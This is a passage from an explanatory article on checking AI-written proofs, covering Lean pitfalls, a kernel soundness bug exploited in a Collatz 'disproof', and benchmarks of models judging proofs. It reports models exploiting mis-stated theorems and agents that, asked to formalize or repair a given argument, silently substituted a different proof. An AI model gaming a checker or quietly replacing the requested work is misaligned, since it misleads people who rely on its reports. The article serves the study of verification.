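Software does most of the checking for the last three, but only someone who understands the mathematics can judge whether a statement is the intended one.

### Statements that are subtly wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ when k is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that is essentially this:

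`∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k`

The Lean statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ looks right, but it is false because Lean's ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because Lean only requires a statement to be meaningful.

Other conventions cause similar mistakes. Lean parses `f 1/2` as f(1)/2, so if f(x) = x², an author who meant f(1/2) = 1/4 gets 1/2 instead. Subtraction in ℕ stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the claim that n − 1 + 1 = n fails at n = 0.

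An author usually discovers a false statement eventually, because nobody can prove it. AI systems can speed this up. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on a Lean proof under one coordinator. An agent that suspects a lemma is false looks for a counterexample and checks it in Lean. If the main theorem is false, the system can return a machine-checked refutation. The agents may rewrite their own lemmas but not the theorem they have to prove.

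It is more dangerous when a mistake makes a statement too easy to prove. The Lean version of the theorem on uniform limits ends with the claim that, for every ε > 0, the following holds:

`∃ δ : ℝ, δ > 0 ∧ ∀ y : ℝ, |y - x| < δ → |g y - g x| < ε`

Here `∧` means "and". If the author types `→` instead, the line means "there is a δ such that, if δ is positive, then g(y) is within ε of g(x) whenever y is within δ of x". δ = 0 satisfies this because 0 is not positive, so the condition never applies. By this definition every function is continuous, including one that jumps. Lean would accept a two-line proof, and a model that keeps trying until Lean accepts something would probably find it quickly. The only warning sign is that the proof no longer uses the assumption of uniform convergence.

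Impossible assumptions have the same effect. No n in ℕ satisfies n < 0, so a theorem that assumes n < 0 can be proved in Lean whatever its conclusion.

Sometimes the code leaves out the main theorem. According to Buzzard, 290 of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them (13%) the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. It seems to Buzzard that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formal versions.

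The three papers OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches. A paper with complete Lean code is therefore much safer from such errors, provided the code proves what the paper claims.

Authors can overstate their own formal results without noticing. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's check of 26 Lean files behind its own pages, using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

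### Compiling the code

Compiling is routine for a small project but can be hard for a large one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in principle delete a user's files.

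Whether a file passes the check depends on the version of Lean. Two of the website's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release, although nobody had changed them.

A Lean proof can compile and still be incomplete. Lean's editor marks a theorem as proved even if it relies on a lemma whose proof is only `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends further checks. One is to list the axioms behind the theorem, because an unfinished proof appears there as an extra axiom. Another is to run the stored proofs through the kernel a second time.

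### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Even a file that passes the check may not prove what it appears to prove. Lean lets authors define their own notation and give familiar names to new definitions, so a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis could concern a different function. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user. It groups AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed with the malicious ones, and recommends a program called comparator for checking them.

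Comparator needs two files. The person who wants the theorem writes a *challenge* file, with the statement and a `sorry` for the proof. The prover supplies a *solution* file with the same statement and a full proof. According to the program's documentation, *Comparator*, it then works in four stages:

1. It compiles both files in a sandbox and exports them in a plain format.
2. It checks that the statement, and every definition that the statement uses, is the same in both.
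3. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through a second, independent one.

In stage 2, comparator would reject a solution with a redefined zeta function, even if the final line matched the challenge exactly. But it cannot check whether the challenge itself is right. If the challenge contains the faulty `→` from the continuity example, a proof with δ = 0 passes all four stages.

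Some challenges also leave part of the statement blank. For instance, the prover might have to fill the blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A prover could instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and correctly prove that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check, by a person if necessary, whenever the prover supplies a definition.

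### Bugs in the kernel

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof on 25 July, after producing it with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but it exploited a missing check in how Lean's kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

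The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, even though a second kernel should protect against this. Nanoda did check the place where the official kernel had a gap, but it had a different bug, and the proof used an expression that triggered both. Nanoda's programmers had already fixed their bug by the time Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the official design.

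The disproof therefore needed two unrelated bugs at once. That would be very unlikely by accident, but less so if a person or model were deliberately looking for a way past both kernels. Adding more kernels makes the search harder, as long as their programmers did not copy from each other.

In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean comes with four additional kernels, and that one command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs them all. One is con-leche, the kernel with a formal proof of its own soundness. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug, so the developers made a version in another programming language, Rust, which uses a different compiler.

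Models rarely seem to look for such bugs on their own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), the programmer behind con-leche, reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. When several up-to-date kernels accept a proof, a wrong or incomplete statement is much more likely than a faulty kernel. About one in eight of OpenAI's Lean files lacked the main theorem, whereas exploiting the kernels required an unusual proof and two separate bugs.

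### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known dispute about what Lean has checked concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing), and f is an external force such as gravity. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these problems.

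OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, finishing 88 hours after the company started its first agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. OpenAI published both the written proof and the Lean code.

Three questions about this result have different answers: whether the formal theorem is proved, whether the written argument is right, and whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

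The formal theorem is proved. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and even the strongest critics of OpenAI's translation accept that the theorem is correct.

### Whether the written argument is right

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not follow its written proof, and therefore does not show that the written proof is correct. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

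Lean can accept a formal proof even when the written proof it was based on is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative for every x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on the claim that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, although p(0) = 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

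In *autoformalization*, AI translates written mathematics into a formal language. The model usually revises its translation until the proof checker Lean accepts it, and no step compares the result with the original reasoning. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it, so a passed check does not show that the original argument was correct.

#### Four derivatives or five

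One mismatch between the written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code is a bookkeeping difference in how many derivatives a bound uses. The proof starts with a smooth function F, with average zero, on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. It needs the function φ, also with average zero, whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. The written proof bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest results in the Lean code use derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

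The number in the written proof comes from splitting F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂) other than (0, 0). Let |k| be the distance from (0, 0) to k.

- If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, wave k has a size of at most a constant times |k|^(−m−4).
- To get φ, the prover divides wave k by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This can be as small as about 1/|k|, so the division can make the wave larger by a factor of |k|.
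- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m, again apart from a constant.

Wave k therefore contributes at most a constant times |k|^(−3). The number of pairs at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r^(−3) = 1/r², which is finite. With m + 3 derivatives, this method would give the sum of 1/r, which is infinite. With m + 5, it gives the sum of 1/r³, which converges faster than the sum of 1/r².

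The Lean proof takes the safer option, so its bound is weaker. The calculation above shows that the written proof's bound is also correct, but the Lean results that Bastounis and colleagues examined do not establish it. F is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as needed, and the extra one matters only if a later step counts derivatives. Still, a mathematician who reuses the four-derivative bound because "the paper was checked in Lean" is relying on a step that these Lean results don't cover.

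#### A different route to a bound

The second mismatch is greater because the method also changes. One lemma shows that two solutions of the equations have the same velocity. As a step towards this, the written proof bounds an integral inside a region of size R using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from point to point. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare, and the Lean bound does not directly imply the written one.

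The written proof relies here on a published theorem about operators called the Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators, which requires an extra derivative. GPT-6 Astra may have taken this approach because the simpler fact was easier to prove from what was already available in Lean, though OpenAI's code does not show why.

#### How much the mismatches matter

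The two mismatches show that a reader cannot assume Lean has checked each written step, though neither is evidence of a mistake in the written proof, and two bounds are a small part of a long paper. Knowing that the theorem is true doesn't show that the written steps are correct, because a true theorem can have a faulty proof, as in many of the papers Lamport counted.

Bastounis and colleagues also show theoretically that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical language is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it in general. No method can therefore resolve the ambiguities in every possible text. This result has little bearing on a particular paper, though, and their own comparison shows that people can find mismatches in one with help from a model and careful manual checking.

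Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language would not avoid the problem, because someone would have to compare the new text with both the code and the original. A project can avoid the problem by having no separate written proof. Torres points out that with the Lean-only proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people only had to check the formal statement. But this also meant that nobody could learn the argument by reading a paper.

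### Whether it is the theorem people wanted

The official problem, which Charles Fefferman formulated in 2000, has four versions, and proving any one is enough for the prize. Proving A or B means showing that smooth flows stay smooth. Proving C or D means showing that they can break down, and the prover may choose a smooth external force f. OpenAI's agents proved C and D.

Most specialists had been interested in flows with no external force. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago says that "the Clay Problem is settled" but the main problem is not. Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa laid out the method of using a force, replies that every known fluid is under some kind of force. But the force in OpenAI's proof is very contrived, and three mathematicians soon proved that the method cannot work without such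 a force.

No computer check could have settled this disagreement. Version C is a precise statement, and OpenAI proved it. Whether it was the right question depends on what mathematicians hoped to learn about fluids. Aletheia's trivial answers to Erdős's problems raised a similar issue, but in this case Fefferman's text explicitly allows a force.

Torres reports that on 20 November, Terence Tao discussed a claimed proof of blow-up without a force and described it as readable but incomplete.

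### What people still have to read

After Lean checks a proof, a person still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. How much they have to read depends more on the theorem than on the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, however long its proof is, takes one line to state using whole numbers and powers that Mathlib already defines. Mathlib also contains the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

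Statements that need new definitions take much longer to check. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the still-open Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The file containing Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups uses more than 250,000 lines outside Mathlib. About 5,600 of them, or 2%, contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. At 100 lines an hour, a specialist could read these in 56 hours. The 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem would take 130,000 hours at the same speed, but nobody has to read them to trust the theorem.

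The 2% is consistent with a more general estimate. According to *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of personal notes, the paper *Lean Atlas* argues that 95% to 99% of proofs need no human review if one trusts Lean and Mathlib. The exact percentage depends on how much of the code consists of definitions.

Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions in the classification carefully. In his view, by far the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But a definition that was too broad would let extra groups onto the list and make completeness easier to prove. Proving known facts about each defined group, such as its number of elements,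 would help catch such mistakes.

People used to do much of this checking while writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, ran to 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human work. Anyone who spent that long on a proof had to understand its definitions. AI produced the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so somebody now has to set aside time to read the definitions.

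In a shared library, experts can check a definition once, and every later theorem can use it. Mathlib, one such library, has more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. If it included the definitions for the Hodge conjecture, someone checking a future proof might need to read only a few new lines.

A passed computer check does not shorten the work of checking a written proof. Anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI's own argument for Navier–Stokes is correct, or to reuse one of its lemmas, still has to read the steps involved, and that work grows with the length of the proof.

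## Checking a written proof by reading it

Most written proofs come without complete Lean code, so a person or model, called a *verifier*, has to read them and judge whether they are valid. Models read much faster than people, but many are prone to *over-acceptance*, which means passing invalid proofs.

### How well models judge proofs

Kong and colleagues, who tested how well models write proofs, also built VerifierBench to test how well models judge them. It contains 888 proofs that models wrote for university-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end rather than stopping at the first mistake, because models' proofs often contain harmless slips before the error that ruins the argument. The experts marked the recoverable errors and the first fatal one, and labeled each proof valid or invalid.

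The model being tested gives a verdict and explains it. In the last column below, a rejection counts only if the explanation also agrees with the experts' analysis.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
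| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected almost three-quarters of the invalid proofs, but its reasons were wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of those cases. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons were right more than nine times out of ten.

Models would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues dropped proofs that were trivial to judge and kept those on which a model's verdict changed from one reading to the next. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both tests, the models that wrote better proofs also rejected more of the invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across eleven models, but they tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). If this pattern continues, newer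 models will accept fewer invalid proofs but may also reject more valid ones.

GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated a conventional omission or unusual notation as a serious error. Of the 112 invalid proofs it passed, 99 had errors in reasoning or structure, such as an unjustified leap or a missing case. Kong and colleagues think that models struggle to find these errors because doing so requires a view of the whole argument. GPT-5.5 missed 25 structural errors in other models' proofs, although it seldom made such errors in its own, where they caused only 2 of its 94 failures.

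### What a verdict is worth

How much a verdict should change a reader's confidence in a proof depends on how confident the reader was beforehand. Suppose 70 of 100 proofs are valid. At the rates above, GPT-5.5 would accept about 55 of the valid proofs and 8 of the 30 invalid ones, so a proof it accepts has an 87% chance of being valid, up from 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 would accept 67 valid proofs and 19 invalid ones, so a proof it accepts has only a 78% chance.

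The order is reversed for rejections, since a proof that GPT-5.5 rejects still has a 40% chance of being valid, compared with 18% for one that Opus rejects. A strict verifier's approvals are more reliable than a lenient one's, but its rejections are less reliable.

In general, if a share t of proofs is valid, and a verifier accepts a share a of the valid proofs and a share b of the invalid ones, an accepted proof is valid with probability

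ta / (ta + (1 − t)b).

If only 10% of proofs are valid, as may be true of attempts at hard open problems, a proof that GPT-5.5 approves still has only a 25% chance of being valid. The same effect explains why most of the answers to Erdős's problems that Aletheia approved were wrong.

### Reading the same proof eight times

A model may detect an error in one reading of a proof and miss it in the next, so Kong and colleagues' automatic grader reads each proof eight times and accepts only proofs that pass every time.

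In a single reading, the grader accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs and 23% of the invalid ones. A stricter rule accepts a proof only if all eight readings accept it. If the readings were independent, this rule would accept an invalid proof with probability 0.23⁸, or less than one in 100,000, but it would also accept only 19% of the valid proofs. In practice, it accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15% of the invalid ones, so it rejected fewer of both than it would have with independent readings. The eight readings caught about as many invalid proofs as 1.3 independent ones would have.

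The grader evidently repeats the same mistakes. For example, it may pass 15% of invalid proofs every time it reads them, and pass each of the others in about one reading out of eleven. If a proof had to pass every reading, the grader would then accept 23% of invalid proofs after one reading, 16% after two, and 15% after three or more, because more readings can't catch an error that the model always misses. The sample was small, but the result is very far from what we would expect if the errors in each reading were independent.

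A second model can catch some of the errors that the first one always misses, although different models make many of the same mistakes. Giving the first model a different task, such as checking a single lemma, may also help. Many models reject steps in isolation that they accept in the middle of a proof, so a model that has approved a whole proof eight times might still reject one of its lemmas.

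### Models as readers of human papers

A reader can check a specific objection to a proof, but has to trust a bare verdict on whether the proof is correct. Castillo-Ramirez, who confirmed all five mistakes that AI reported in a few dozen published papers, considers being able to check objections the main advantage of the method. For example, if someone shows him why Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2, he can verify it in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals offer an AI check when authors submit a paper, and that referees then examine any concrete objections.

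False alarms would add little to the referees' work. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 60 AI papers, then to recheck each one and discard those that seemed unfounded. They checked 316 flagged mistakes themselves and confirmed 263, so a reader would have had to dismiss about one false alarm per paper. They were judging their own system, so they may have been a little generous.

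One published example involves a theorem about a method that turns a network of nodes and arrows into a list of numbers. The proof takes two networks with the same list and concludes that they have the same end nodes, each with the same numbers attached. GPT-5 flagged this step because the list records which numbers occur but not which node each one belongs to. The conclusion doesn't follow even if every formula in the quoted passage is correct, so a reader who only checked the calculations would have missed the gap.

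The system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 papers, and most of those mistakes were minor, so a flag by itself is weak evidence about a paper's quality. A paper without flags can also be wrong. When Bianchi and colleagues deliberately inserted mistakes, the system found 67% of the mathematical ones and 54% of the wrong cross-references.

In the most prominent case of AI reading human work, Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis within about eight hours. Masullo had spent 12 years writing the draft, which is 940 pages long. A person would have to read about two pages a minute to finish it in eight hours.

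But Masullo already knew that the draft had errors. According to the Chinese-language news report *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026), chapter 13, which should reach the conclusion, is only a placeholder. Masullo says that the text is nowhere near ready to submit and that the last chapters in particular contain many mistakes. The episode is good evidence that AI helps people find problems in a long text quickly, but weak evidence that it does so accurately, because there is no count of the false alarms or of the errors that nobody found.

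羅 also reports that the mathematical physicist John Baez observed that some AI agents, asked to repair the gaps in Masullo's proof, switched halfway through to the proof by Alpöge and Claude. Similarly, when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to put a wrong argument into Lean, it produced a correct one instead. Even if the new proof is valid in each case, it doesn't fix the original argument.

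### An audit of ten results from OpenAI

People have also checked AI's written proofs. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in fields including geometry, group theory and quantum information. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote Lean versions of the main results. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of the ten chapters.

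The assessments identify no confirmed serious error in any main result, but several are incomplete, and chapters 4, 6 and 9 have only one each. A reviewer of chapter 1 independently calculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. The two assessments of chapter 8 differ on how much revision it needs. One recommends a major revision because several steps, including the limits and the hypotheses behind some inequalities, are too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that chapter as incompletely verified rather than incorrect, since nobody has found a false step in it.

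Ten proofs are also a small sample. Even if reviewers had checked all ten completely and found no error, the true error rate could be as high as about 26%. OpenAI chose which results to announce, so they may be better than its model's typical work. Sienicki and Sienicki organized the reviews and wrote some of them, so they are not independent judges of the reviews' quality.

A reviewer made the most instructive mistake. Chapter 6 is about games that players repeat many times at once. Let W_i be the event that they win round i, and W_D the event that they win every round in a set D. One lemma uses the condition that, given W_D, the average probability of *not* winning one of the other rounds is greater than δ. The typeset manuscript marks "not" with a bar over W_i. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning.

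The two versions can give opposite answers. If the players win each remaining round with probability 0.9 and δ is 0.2, the condition in the manuscript is false, because 0.1 is less than 0.2. Without the bar it is true, because 0.9 is greater than 0.2. Sienicki and Sienicki were themselves the reviewers, and they objected that the condition was the wrong way round. Their objection was reasonable for the formula without the bar, which may even have a counterexample, but that formula was not in the manuscript. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page, and they warn that any account still listing it as a confirmed error is out of date.

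Errors in text extracted from a PDF can mislead a model, or several models given the same text. Bianchi and colleagues chose papers printed in a single column and avoided older ones, partly to reduce such errors. If an objection depends on a sign, a bar or an index, the reader should take the few seconds needed to check the original page before arguing about the mathematics.

### Where a reader's time is best spent

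A referee who has two days to check an 80-page proof written by a model has to choose which parts to read closely. The evidence favors starting with short parts where errors are common and a model is a poor substitute for a human reader.

Checking a proof starts with the statement and its definitions. On Kong and colleagues' benchmark, 41 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures came from misjudging what to prove or misreading the problem, and 50 of Aletheia's answers to Erdős's problems were technically correct but addressed a different question. A reader can often find such errors in the first few pages.

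A useful next step is to list the theorem's hypotheses and find where the proof uses each one. Suppose a proof that a limit of continuous functions is continuous never uses the hypothesis of uniform convergence. Either the theorem holds without that hypothesis or the proof has a gap. Here the proof must have a gap, because the continuous functions xⁿ converge pointwise on [0, 1] to a discontinuous function.

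Cited theorems need a similar check. Models have presented false statements as standard and applied real theorems outside their conditions, so a reader should open each important source and check that the theorem's conditions hold in the proof. Asking another model whether the result is well known is not enough, because both may have learned the same mistaken version.

Parameter order is easiest to check in a table like the one for the sampling proof, where N depends on K, and δ depends on N. If a lemma 200 lines later enlarges K by an amount that depends on δ, then K depends on itself, and the proof fails unless its author can remove the circularity. The reader can see this from the table without checking any inequalities. In the audit, reviewers of chapter 3 also recommended this check for OpenAI's proof, which has several layers of nested parameters and relies on results whose conventions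 have to match.

A reader can check routine algebra last, because computational slips caused very few of GPT-5.5's failures and computers are very good at algebra. The reader could work through a sample of the calculations and leave the rest to software or another model.

### Litt's warning about long calculations

This advice conflicts with Daniel Litt's warning that models make crucial mistakes deep in long calculations, where they are hard to find. Litt has since become more impressed with the models. According to Be Giant's August article *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he conceded a bet in which he had doubted that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. But a model that writes better papers can still make mistakes that are hard to find, so his warning is still worth testing.

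Checking a random sample of lines is a poor way to find a single crucial mistake. If one line of a 200-line calculation is wrong, a reader who checks 20 lines at random has a 90% chance of missing it. Sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether an author is careless, because if ten lines are wrong, the same sample has a 66% chance of finding at least one of them.

Having a model check the whole calculation works better than having a person check a sample of it. If the model finds 67% of mathematical mistakes, as in Bianchi and colleagues' test with planted mistakes, it is far more likely than the person to find the bad line. Together they would find it about 70% of the time if their errors were independent, so most of the benefit comes from the model. They would still miss it about 30% of the time, which is too often for a step that the theorem depends on.

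For a chain of equalities, a numerical test is much more reliable than reading. The reader chooses a value for each variable and compares the first expression with the last. If they differ, some line in between is false. Comparing the first expression with the middle one then shows which half to search. Repeating this halving finds a single false line among 200 in about eight comparisons. Simple tests of this kind exposed most of the false formulas in Bailey's experiment.

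Numerical tests can miss errors. A false identity can agree with the correct one at the values the reader tries, as the false formula for 2/ζ(s) does for every coefficient below 30. Inequalities are harder to test, because a bound the argument does not support may still hold in every example. A proof made of error bounds, such as the one for MIP* = RE, would mostly pass a numerical test even with several factors missing.

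A reader can also find the crucial line by applying the argument to a case where the conclusion is false. Some step must then fail, as the choice of N does for the functions xⁿ. If the reader can't find that step, the argument has a gap, possibly in a passage its author called routine.

The most dependable way to check a long calculation is to formalize in Lean only the lemma that contains it. The Lean proof may take a different route from the written one, as it did for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. This matters little for a lemma, because the rest of the proof uses only the lemma's statement. Once Lean has confirmed that statement, the theorem doesn't depend on whether the paper's 200 lines of calculation are right.

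Given Litt's warning, a reader can skip the lines of a calculation only if something other than checking a sample confirms the result, at least when the conclusion depends on that calculation. An author's claim that a passage is routine is not a reason to skip it.

### Whether trust in a proof needs human readers

Some critics think that any checking procedure misses the reason people trust proofs. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain it to each other, simplify its proof, use it in their own work and notice if it conflicts with something they know. The three were objecting to long mechanical proofs that computer programs are correct. Nobody wants to read such a proof or tell a colleague about it, so it never goes through this process.

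Their view contrasts with Hilbert's definition as Nesterov restates it, in which a list of formal statements is a proof whether or not anyone reads it. Chu (2026) takes the social view of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*. Writing on the day the proof was announced, Chu says that Lean certificates "alone cannot be trusted" and that the real test is extensive peer review.

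For proofs in Lean, the objection is weak as a claim about correctness. Specialists studied the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem for decades without noticing its false assertion, which Lean's kernel would have rejected immediately. Alpöge's proof was correct, but an expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that his outline of it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

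Trust in a Lean proof is still partly social. People believe a Lean proof because several programmers have written kernels independently, others have looked for bugs in them, and mathematicians have read the definitions in Mathlib. De Millo and his colleagues were right that trust comes from many people using and testing something. With Lean, people test the kernel and the library, which thousands of proofs share, instead of each proof.

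The objection is stronger for a model's written proof, which no kernel has checked. David Holmes, a co-author of a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for it, could answer questions, and "would be embarrassed if someone found a mistake". The fear of embarrassment makes people check their work before they publish it, so a referee can assume that an experienced author has at least tried the obvious tests. Hexagon, a new preprint server, tries to restore some of this accountability by requiring a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand.

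Some philosophers have taken the objection further, arguing that a model may use a word such as "converges" correctly in every case anyone has looked at, yet not mean by it what mathematicians mean. Readers could then never be sure that its proof is about the right concept. But teachers also have only their students' use of words as evidence of what they mean, and they don't conclude that students can't prove anything. If a proof spells out its definitions, readers can also check it against those definitions, whatever the writer had in mind.

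A second argument is that models' proofs are harder to check than people's, so checking cannot make up for the lack of initial trust in them. This is partly true, because mathematicians treat clumsy writing and odd notation as signs that an author is confused, and a model's text reads smoothly even where the reasoning fails. But the argument depends on people checking alone and line by line. A counterexample is convincing whoever finds it, and AI makes it easier to look for one.

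OpenAI's ten results suggest that the social process can work for AI's proofs too. Within weeks of the announcement, mathematicians had used the method from chapter 3 to construct new examples. Chapter 7 shows that a certain problem is hard to solve even approximately, with answers allowed to be off by a factor of up to n^(1/400). Sienicki and Sienicki cite a later paper that raises this factor to almost n^(1/8). If the problem is hard with the larger allowance, it is also hard with the smaller one, so the later proof supports the earlier theorem without relying on it. Some of the follow-up papers also used AI, so they are less independent as checks than such papers used to be.

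Even if every AI proof were certain to be correct, one could still object that it might not provide understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that mathematics is about understanding, not just answers. He adds that answers and understanding are hard to separate in practice, because people who lack the understanding often cannot work out which question to ask. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

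The same essay quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao calls for less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes refereeing and explaining results. Chu points out that mathematicians currently get little reward for this work. If that does not change, AI will keep producing written proofs faster than people are willing to read them.
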